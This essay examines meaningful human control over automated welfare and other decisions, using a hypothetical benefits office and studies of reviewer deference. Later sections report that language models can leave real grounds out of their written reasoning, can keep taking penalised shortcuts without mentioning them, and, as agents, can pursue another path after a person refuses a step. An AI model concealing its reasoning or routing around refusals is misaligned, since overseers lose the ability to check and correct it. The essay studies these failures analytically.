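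Robbins's own examples have the same problem. "Loitering" already suggests that the man has no good reason to be there, since nobody would call waiting for a bus loitering. A purely descriptive output can also settle a case by what it omits, such as a summary that lists three missed payments but leaves out the hospital letter.

The proposal is useful even without a sharp line between facts and values, because replacing "high risk" with the facts behind it gives the officer something she can verify. The drawback is greatest where the software's advantage lies in patterns too complicated to state as facts. An office that followed Robbins strictly would have to give up the score in those cases, even if it was more accurate than the officers.

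### What the human is there for

Davidovic argues that calls for meaningful human control are unhelpful until someone says what the control is for. She lists five purposes: safety and precision, responsibility, dignity, democratic engagement or consent, and the stability of institutions. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles for the human, including slowing a system down and protecting human jobs. On both accounts, the purpose determines which powers and information the human needs.

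An officer whose role is to correct errors must be good at noticing them and able to change the result. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that the US state of Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, accused those who failed to reply of fraud, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent in cases that a human had reviewed.

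Human review may not explain the whole difference, because the reviewed cases may have been of a different kind. A process that gets 44 percent of its accusations wrong is still very bad. When the purpose is accuracy, Davidovic would let the evidence alone decide where to put the human. If reviewers make the results worse, accuracy is no reason for an office to have them.

Crootof and colleagues say that an officer whose role is to give reasons must have insight into the software's decision but need not have the power to change it. A claimant can judge whether to appeal if she tells him accurately why his claim failed, but if she doesn't know why, any explanation she gives is made up afterwards.

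When human control is meant to make someone responsible, there is more choice about where to put the human. The council could make the head of service answerable instead of the officer who signs. For some kinds of legal liability, clearly assigning responsibility may be enough. Moral blame requires more, and Davidovic suggests that the responsible person needs enough of an explanation to form a justified belief about the output.

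People who care about dignity often object to a machine making an important decision about a person, however accurate the machine is. The strong version of this view is that having a human decision-maker is itself a form of respect. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a weaker version may be easier to accept, in which the human protects dignity by doing something for the person, such as considering their circumstances or letting them contest the decision. A human who hurriedly signs off on the machine's decision might satisfy the strong version but not the weaker one.

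These purposes can conflict. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* describes how Flint, Michigan, stopped using highly effective software for finding defective water pipes in 2018. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to human decisions and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals who want to protect their jobs often argue instead that they are needed to correct errors. If they stated their real aim, the public could decide whether the jobs were worth any extra mistakes.

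An organisation could exploit a purpose-based standard by choosing the purpose afterwards. If Owen catches no errors, the council can say that he was there to reassure claimants. Crootof and colleagues propose that lawmakers state the human's role whenever they require a human, or make designers state it, with possible fines for designers who refuse or describe it inaccurately. This would help inspectors, but lawmakers would still have to choose between the purposes. Article 22A requires human involvement to be meaningful but does not specify its purpose.

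Huq questions whether these purposes require a human at all. He considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy and the person's interests in taking part and receiving reasons, and concludes that none justifies a general right. He thinks a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, would usually address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination better.

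One of Huq's examples is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The mistake was found only when one conscientious person looked into it. If accuracy is all that matters, a better background check would have served her as well as that person did, and sooner. Huq's argument is less convincing for claimants who want someone to listen to them, because greater accuracy does not give them a hearing.

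### Blame without control

Some critics begin with what happens to the reviewer when a decision goes wrong. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are automated except for a human who rubber-stamps the results. In one of his cases, a border police force uses software to pick out airline passengers as possible criminals. An officer can ignore the software in theory, but Wagner thinks this highly unlikely in practice, partly because the force uses each search to test whether the software is picking the right people. The officer is still personally liable for mistakes, while Wagner found no framework that would make the software's developers liable.

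A lack of time can also make a formal power useless. According to figures that Wagner cites, an EU border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The driver of a partly self-driving car needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, by which time the accident may be over.

Wagner thinks the law encourages quasi-automation because it rests on the assumption that either a human or a machine must be at fault, so the rules for automated decisions no longer apply once a human is added. He proposes seven criteria for identifying quasi-automation: the reviewer's time, qualifications, liability, support, access to information, agency, and how far she has to adapt to the system.

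Wagner treats heavy liability as evidence that an organisation may have included a human to have someone to blame, whereas many people would take it as a sign that someone is in charge. His interpretation is plausible for a poorly paid moderator who has a few seconds to judge each image, but it would be misleading for a surgeon, who has both heavy liability and real control.

Wagner's definition of agency requires a reviewer to have the authority to change decisions and to use it regularly. Ines has the authority but has never changed a decision. Wagner says only that very rare disagreement makes it "highly likely" that a reviewer has too little agency, so Ines's record is evidence that she has too little but doesn't prove it.

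*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) provides the best-known image for misplaced blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects the technology by taking the blame for a failure, although she had little control over the system. An *Observer* column, *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car.

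Crootof and colleagues give a clear example, the collision of the American warship *McCain*. The ship's touchscreen controls were prone to errors, so its captain ran them in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer the steering without noticing. The ship turned unexpectedly and collided with another vessel. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

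Elish's idea helps identify where blame may be unfair, but it does not settle how much control a person needs before blame becomes fair. The captain did choose manual mode, and Owen does choose to sign. Shifting the blame also does not by itself give anyone control. If the council had to compensate claimants for Owen's mistakes, it would have a stronger reason to explain the score to him, but that alone would not help him understand it.

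Wagner recommends the approach of European aviation rules, which protect front-line staff from punishment for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, as part of an argument about the many human choices that go into AI products.

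Chiodo and colleagues also want the law to avoid making scapegoats of reviewers, but they find an unavoidable trade-off between assigning legal responsibility and making a system explainable. For example, if an officer answers twenty questions while the software works on a claim, she learns a good deal about how it reached the result, but it becomes harder to tell whether a wrongful refusal was due to one of her answers or to one of the software's steps in between.

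### When a human only seems to decide

The claimant sees only the letter, which may give a false impression of who made the decision. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) therefore distinguishes whether a human is involved from whether one appears to be.

| | **A human is involved** | **No human is involved** |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
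| **No human appears to be involved** | Faux automation | Full automation |

(A skeuomorph is a design that imitates an older one, such as an electric candle shaped like a wax one.) They count a human as involved if she has meaningful discretion over particular cases, which excludes people who only design the system. The council's heating payment is therefore fully automated on their account, even though people control it on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's.

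Colin's refusals are examples of skeuomorphic humanity. Faux automation is the opposite. Wagner's example is companies that pretend an advanced AI system transcribes customers' voicemail when call centre staff do it.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that both kinds of mismatch harm individuals and the public. A claimant who believes an officer weighed his case may spend his appeal disputing her reasoning when the mistake was in the software's data. Voters cannot properly debate whether the council should automate refusals if every refusal seems to come from a person.

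Organisations have a reason to keep up the appearance of human control. Crootof and colleagues cite research by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people regarded a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. An officer's signature may therefore make a refusal more acceptable even if she contributed nothing else to the decision.

Appearances can matter in their own right. Judges in the United States must withdraw from a case if they merely seem biased, because people might otherwise lose faith in the courts. But making appearance match reality does not create control. If the council wrote, "Our software refused your claim, and an officer signed this letter without reading your file," the claimant would know what to complain about, but nobody would have considered his case.

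The four-way division is also too coarse for many signed decisions, as Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge. Someone can have more or less discretion, and others may know that a human is present but misunderstand her role. A claimant who receives a letter from Owen may correctly believe that Owen read his file but wrongly believe that Owen's own view of it determined the result.

### Control as a property of the organisation

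Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) shifts the focus from the reviewer to the institution. According to Crick's summary of the account in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), whether oversight is substantive or ceremonial depends on the institution's competence, information, incentives and capacity. Green also relies on institutions, but mainly to decide whether to adopt an algorithm.

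The evidence on deference supports this approach. Polish clerks with the same software deferred far more in some job centres than in others. Ruth might stop signing refusals she doubts if she moved to an office that did not penalise overrides. An inspector who examined clerks one at a time could miss why they defer.

Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar argument from engineering. He regards control as a property of the whole system of people, software and rules. In his view, that system includes the person affected by a decision, who needs to know that AI played a part and to have an effective way to challenge the decision.

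The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's result. Crick adds that the reviewer must also have real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Farida meets the committee's condition but not Crick's.

Safety engineers already regulate some organisations in this way. Crootof and colleagues describe American rules for systems that stop trains automatically. Designers must allow for operators' imperfect memory and limited ability to process information. They must put displays near the controls that affect them and use no more than seven colours. Companies must also keep logs of hazards and record their assumptions about human performance, so that someone can later check whether the assumptions were right.

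Similarly, a benefits office might record the assumption that an officer with 15 minutes per claim will notice eight out of ten wrong scores, and then test that assumption with planted errors.

A well-run institution can still fail an individual. If nobody read a claimant's file, the council's training programme and average catch rate do not answer his complaint, because the test in Article 22A is whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision about him. There is also a risk that when the institution is responsible, no particular person feels responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition guards against this by requiring at least one individual who understands the system and knows that others may hold her to account.

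### Ines, Owen and Farida compared

The table applies each account to the three officers. It lists the purposes separately because they lead to different verdicts. The last column gives the question whose answer mainly determines the verdict.

| Account | Ines | Owen | Farida | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracking and tracing** | Controlled | Controlled if the score responds to the right facts and someone else can answer for it | Depends on whether management's reasons are the relevant ones | Neither |
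| **Only descriptive outputs** | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled | Neither |
| **Purpose: correcting errors** | Served | Not served | Not served | Both |
| **Purpose: giving reasons** | Served | Not served | Partly served | Deference, if the reasons must be the officer's own |
| **Purpose: bearing responsibility** | Served | Doubtful | Not served | Mainly centrality |
| **Purpose: protecting dignity** | Served | Served if a human decision is enough | Doubtful | Mainly centrality |
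| **Quasi-automation** | Probably not, despite her record | Probably | Yes | Both |
| **Moral crumple zone** | No | Largely | Yes | Centrality |
| **Apparent and actual involvement** | Match | Unclear | Do not match | Centrality |
| **Institutional control** | Present if the office would notice a decline in her work | Absent | Absent | Neither on its own |

Ines does well on every account except that of Robbins, who objects to the software itself because it labels claims as high risk and drafts refusals. On a more lenient reading of his rule, Ines would pass because she reaches her own conclusion from the bank statements, but Owen would still fail because he lets the software's label replace his own judgment.

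The verdicts on Owen depend on whether the reviewer must personally understand the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow someone else to understand it, such as a council analyst who knows it well and accepts responsibility for how the office uses it. If the officer must be able to give reasons, the analyst helps only if she passes her understanding on to Owen. Even then, if he signs only because the score is high, he can explain why the software gave that score but has no reason of his own for refusing the claim. This is the only place in the table where deference alone can decide the verdict.

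Farida never defers, so she would pass a test of deference alone. The failure lies in the process, because nothing she decides can change the result for a claimant the software has refused. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, the office never puts a real query to her. Her manager could put one to himself by opening the file, but he restores the software's answer as a matter of routine.

Her case is also the hardest for the account based on reasons. The refusals respond to what management wants, much as the unlawful attack responds to what the commander wants. If management's wish to save money is a relevant reason, the refusals are under meaningful human control, and the managers are to blame for them. If only the entitlement rules are relevant, nobody has control, because the only person who applies them to the case cannot affect the outcome.

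An inspector could easily miss what is happening to Farida's claimants. In the software's log, the inspector would see a knowledgeable officer who spends a reasonable time on each file and overrides about a dozen refusals a month, which is better evidence of involvement than Ines could offer. To find the problem, the inspector would have to compare the decisions officers enter with the letters claimants receive.

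## Why capability and opacity raise the stakes

Farida could tell when the fraud software was wrong, but her manager reversed her overrides. An officer can also have the opposite problem, where every override stands but she has no good way of deciding when to make one. There is an argument that better algorithms will put most reviewers in that position:

1. A reviewer can disagree with an output for a reason only if she has her own view of the case or some insight into the grounds of the output.
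2. More advanced systems use more data than a person can review, on grounds that a person cannot read, so she has less of both.
3. As the system's errors become rarer, she pays less attention and loses practice at judging cases herself.
4. So her formal power to override outlasts her ability to use it well.

The argument depends on both capability and opacity. Opacity is the degree to which a reviewer cannot know or understand the grounds for an output. If the argument is right, an inspector could still find the power to override in officers' job descriptions long after that power had stopped protecting any claimant.

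### Reasons to disagree

A reviewer can sometimes check an output without knowing the reasons behind it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, call an algorithm inscrutable only if nobody can independently verify its predictions on receiving them. Even if no one can follow how facial recognition software works, a person may still be able to compare the two photographs. Knowing the reasons behind an output can also be enough to judge it. An officer who learns that a score of 91 rests on a mistyped income can reject the score before reading the file.

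The argument leaves out the system's record, which can also give an officer reasons to doubt a score. If she knows that the software does badly with self-employed claimants, she has good reason to distrust a high score for a self-employed plumber, even if she knows nothing else about him. But she then knows only that the score is poor evidence, so to decide the claim she still has to read the file or pass it to someone who can.

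Reviewers also cannot easily find out for themselves how well a system performs. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how it performed overall. A benefits officer has the same difficulty, and only her office can collect the figures she needs to judge a system's overall performance.

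### More data, and grounds that nobody can read

Sarid and Ben-Zvi quote the example of an algorithm that predicts which shoes people like from the fruit they eat for breakfast. The prediction may be accurate, but nobody can confirm it by reasoning from the fruit. A fraud program could likewise use patterns in the time of day people pay their bills, found by comparing millions of accounts. Ines could read every page of one claimant's file and still not know whether such a pattern meant anything.

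A more capable system is not necessarily harder to check. Sánchez describes a trial of software that marks suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors using it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8 percent of patients, compared with 40.4 percent without it. In another trial, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

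Sánchez suggests that the doctors in the colonoscopy trial benefited because they could check a mark by looking at the spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis because the GPT-4 trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared. Newer models would probably score higher alone than GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but a higher score would not help a doctor recognise when the model was wrong.

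If Sánchez is right, opacity matters less when the output points to something a person can look up. If software marks three undeclared payments, the officer can check the payments and disagree, even if she doesn't know how the software found them.

### The control problem

Zerilli and colleagues draw on decades of research into pilots, drivers and plant operators to explain why reviewers stop paying attention. As automation improves, people who used to do a job watch a machine do it instead. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that this arrangement is odd, because an organisation hands decisions to a computer when people are not good enough at them, then asks a person to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable.

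The control problem has four parts. The system may work too fast, or with too much data, for anyone to follow. Nobody can watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour. People come to believe that a system that is usually right is always right. They also lose skills they no longer practise. These difficulties affect experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent them.

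The danger is greatest when a system is reliable enough that people trust it but still makes mistakes that matter. A poor system's frequent mistakes keep people alert, and a nearly perfect system does little harm because it makes few mistakes for people to miss.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) supports this by summarising an experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters with a better AI system read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

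Attention can also fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent and planted defects in some of its work. Some defects made the automatic checks fail, while others were silent and passed them. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They caught 12 of 24 when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came between the failure and the silent defect. The numbers are too small for the rates to be reliable, but a single faultless task may have been enough to undo the effect of seeing a failure.

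The participants did not know that they were missing defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. This fits the first step of the argument, because programming skill lets someone judge the code independently.

The evidence that people lose skill is thinner. Sánchez found one direct study, of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. The share of their colonoscopies without AI that found adenomas fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 percent in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study does not show whether the decline lasted.

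### When checking less is rational

A reviewer who checks less as software improves may simply be using her time well. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to minimise the total time spent, including the time that missed errors cost somebody later. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average and repairing it takes *R* minutes. An error that gets through costs *c* minutes. If *q* is the chance that a draft is wrong, the best time to spend checking it is

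*V* = κ × ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

If *q* is below the threshold *q*†, checking takes more time than it saves, so the worker should not check at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so the threshold is about 0.85 percent.

Applied to 1,000 draft refusals in the benefits office, these figures give a surprising result:

| | Software wrong in 10% of drafts | Software wrong in 1% of drafts |
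|---|---|---|
| **Checking time per draft** | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| **Wrong drafts** | 100 | 10 |
| **Errors the officer finds** | about 92 | about 2 |
| **Errors that get through** | about 8 | about 8 |

The better software saves a lot of time, but just as many claimants receive a wrong refusal. The officer's catch rate falls from 92 to 15 percent, although she makes the best use of her time in both cases. An inspector who required a fixed catch rate would fail her because the software had improved.

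The result also depends on whose time the officer considers. A wrongful refusal may take weeks of the claimant's time and none of hers. If she considers only the hour that a complaint would take her office, *c* is 60 and the threshold rises to 10 percent, so she would check neither version. An office can therefore get its staff to check more by giving wrongful refusals more weight when it evaluates them, or by making errors quicker to find.

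An officer who trusts the software too much does worse than the table suggests. If the software is wrong in 10 percent of drafts but she believes the figure is 1 percent, she saves about 12 minutes per draft and lets through about 85 errors per 1,000 drafts. Once those errors are counted, she loses a net 33.5 minutes per draft.

The model assumes that errors take a predictable time to find, and Lijo tested its predictions on AI reviewers, not on people. When the reviewer was told that errors in the drafts were ten times rarer than they were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs. When it knew the true rate, it let none through.

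### Clearly better than people, or not at all

Zerilli and colleagues think organisations can work around the control problem but cannot cure it. They conclude that organisations should generally not use a tool in high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a competent person. Once a tool is that good, it hardly matters if the reviewer approves everything. They also recommend dividing decisions so that software handles the parts it does clearly better and a person handles the rest. With great care, an office might also use a visibly imperfect tool that draws on information people lack.

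They describe their standard both as better than human and as nearly perfect, but these two thresholds can be far apart. If officers wrongly decide 20 claims in 100 and the software wrongly decides 10, the software is better than people but still well short of perfect. A complacent officer will not correct those 10 errors, though an officer working alone would have made 20.

An office also has to show that its software meets the standard. In Lijo's example, the office would have to audit 352 drafts from the same kind of case and find no errors to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.85 percent. If the rules on income changed, it would have to repeat the audit.

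### People and AI deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations.

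When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

One of the experiments shows both patterns:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds** | 73% | 81% | 90% |

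Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. We would expect this if the argument from capability is right. It is relevant to the benefits officer because in more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. But the experiments may not resemble ordinary work, and some used crowdworkers or students with little experience of the task.

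Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with newer systems. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the advice of Zerilli and colleagues. However, the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

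*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) helps explain the losses. It examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where human help should be most useful. Top-2 assistance, one way of showing people the model's answers, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but by 5.3 points when it was wrong. The smaller gain could not be distinguished from chance.

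People can contribute more when their judgement is combined with the AI's than when they are asked to approve its output. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and machines, in which mixed groups were more accurate than either alone because people and AI made different errors that tended to cancel out. An officer's errors are less likely to differ from the algorithm's once she has seen its score, which is another reason to record her judgement before she sees it.

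### The Swedish mammography trial

The best counter-evidence is a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual two radiologists without AI. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but the difference could be due to chance.

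These radiologists worked in conditions that should produce the control problem, because they used a capable system and almost every scan they read was normal. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found cancer in only 6.4 women per 1,000. Yet the radiologists did better with the system than without it, so a capable system does not always weaken human decisions. A radiologist can check a warning against the image, whereas an officer who receives a fraud score cannot observe the fraud directly.

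*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that, besides advising radiologists, the AI sent high-risk scans to two of them and all others to one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how the system distributed the radiologists' attention. This routing also made the AI's output more central for women with low scores, who lost a second reader because of their score.

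A woman whose cancer the AI misses could be worse off in such a system, even if women as a group are better off. In a small study that Sánchez cites, ten British readers examined scans with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71 percent without it to 39 percent with it. The study deliberately included many AI errors, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

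The Swedish trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system with the first human reader. Per 1,000 women, the AI detected 9.33 cancers and the reader 7.54, but the AI would have recalled 65 women for further tests and the reader 55. Radiologists might still help by preventing some of the ten extra recalls, if they could do so without missing the additional cancers.

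A different design avoids deference at the first reading. *AI software as a third reader* describes a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading.

### Whether explanations restore insight

Giving reviewers explanations of opaque outputs has had discouraging results in tests, and Sánchez gives a technical reason. Many explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. An officer might check every statement in such an explanation and still know little about why the score was high.

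Sometimes the obstacle is secrecy. Rijo reports that on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an organisation that makes an automated decision must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it wants to protect a trade secret, it must put that claim to the competent authority or court instead of refusing to answer. In May 2025 an Austrian court followed the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

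The ruling makes it much harder for a company to withhold everything as a trade secret, as SCHUFA did with its factors and weights. It is less clear what a company must do when it does not know why its model gave someone a particular score. It could accurately describe the data and the method without explaining the score. The duty also concerns what an organisation tells the person affected by an automated decision, so it does not directly help an officer who sees a score in an assisted decision.

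When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning can leave out what actually led to the answer, even though it seems to show the grounds directly. Training can also make the reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model for describing shortcuts in its reasoning, it may keep taking them without mentioning them.

A supplier of benefits software could cause something similar by accident. If it trained a model to write explanations that officers accept, the model might learn to leave out whatever makes officers object. The officers would then override the software less often, and the supplier could mistake that for an improvement.

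### When the output is a reasoned draft

An inspector who suspects that Owen signs refusals because of the score can ask him why a claim failed. Owen will struggle to answer if the software gives him only a number, but if it gives him a two-page draft with reasons, he can repeat them. His answer will then sound like his own judgement, so asking for reasons is no longer a good test of deference. The inspector would learn more by asking what in the file counts in the claimant's favour, particularly if the draft leaves that evidence out.

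Training may not be enough to protect reviewers from a persuasive draft. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors who received language model advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no planted errors. The trial did not include untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

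Language models can also improve human review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that gives people citations when they review default judgments, which courts make when one side does not respond. People using the tool made 62 percent fewer errors about the balance of a debt and 48 percent fewer about the debtor's address, and they worked 24 to 34 percent faster. Such help matters particularly in default cases because the person who could point out a mistake is absent.

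Another approach is to present evidence on several possible answers instead of defending one. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), when the AI was wrong, people chose the correct legal provision 28 percentage points more often with this kind of assistance than with conventional explanations.

A council that wants drafts could therefore require a page reference for every factual statement and a list of the documents that favour the claimant. The officer could check the references quickly. She would still have to search the file for anything missing from the list, such as the hospital letter, but a well-referenced draft might persuade her that this search is unnecessary.

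### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent might fetch a claimant's bank records, compare them with tax data, write to his employer and draft a refusal, asking the officer's permission at each of 40 steps. With 40 chances to intervene, she seems more involved than someone who signs a single letter.

Programmers already work this way, with discouraging results. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little. Anthropic also ran a more informative test. According to the software company Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while an automatic classifier stopped 89 percent. Anthropic used its data to justify making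 automatic approval the default, which also makes its product more convenient.

Even an attentive person can't properly assess some approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that these requests show a command but not its effects. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. People can also make poor choices when they know what they are approving. In one group studied in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions agents took that went beyond their task.

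Refusing a step may not change the result either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) explains that agents look for another path after a refusal. One participant refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the participant could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, many of the 40 requests in the benefits office might not be real queries, because the agent would reach the same decision whatever the officer answered.

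Many organisations still limit how long their agents run without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 68 percent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But more frequent intervention is not necessarily better. Hyrax reports that users of Anthropic's agent reject 39 percent of its plans but only 3 percent of its individual requests. People seem to engage more with a plan than with a long series of small steps.

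The benefits office could therefore ask its officer to approve the plan for investigating a claim and then to decide the claim herself, with few interruptions in between. But if the agent chose which records to fetch, even a blind judgement on the finished file depends partly on the agent, so the office would need some files put together by a person to measure deference properly.

### If the system really is better

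Suppose the office has tested its software thoroughly and found it more accurate than its officers, including for claimants in unusual circumstances. The argument for deferring then applies to the whole office, and insisting on a human decision would lead to more errors. In the hotel review experiment, giving people the final say produced four more wrong answers in every 100 than leaving the task to the AI. If the same happened with benefit claims, the office would have to explain to four more wrongly judged claimants in every 100 what they gained from having a human decide.

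This objection applies only to decisions that have right answers. If the rules let an officer decide whether a family's hardship justifies an exception, there may be no agreed standard by which the software could be more accurate. The objection is also consistent with the officer sometimes having information that the software lacks. But it is strong for the many claims that depend on facts in the records, and there a defender of human control needs an argument that doesn't rest on accuracy.

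Accountability does not require an officer to decide each claim, because the head of the service can answer for the software. An officer who signs outputs she cannot judge mainly adds another person to blame.

Dignity gives a better reason to limit opaque software. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting them as agents, so there is a moral reason not to rely on an inscrutable prediction, even an accurate one. They accept that greater accuracy can outweigh this reason in a particular case, but they worry about the cumulative effect if more and more of public life depends on predictions that nobody can explain. Their argument counts against using an inscrutable score to refuse someone housing support. It offers little support for having an officer approve the refusal, because the officer's signature does not supply the missing reasons.

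The most practical reason to keep people involved is so that decisions can be contested. However accurate the software is on average, a claimant with a hospital letter needs someone who will read it and can change the result. Reviewing only contested decisions would lose little accuracy, because these are often the cases where the claimant knows something the software does not. But people who are ill or do not understand the decision letter may never contest it, so the office would also have to review some uncontested refusals.

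Whoever hears the challenge must still be able to judge a claim. If every officer has spent five years approving drafts, the office may have nobody left who can do that well. To prevent this, it would have to keep some officers deciding ordinary claims without the software, and accept that they will make more mistakes than it would.
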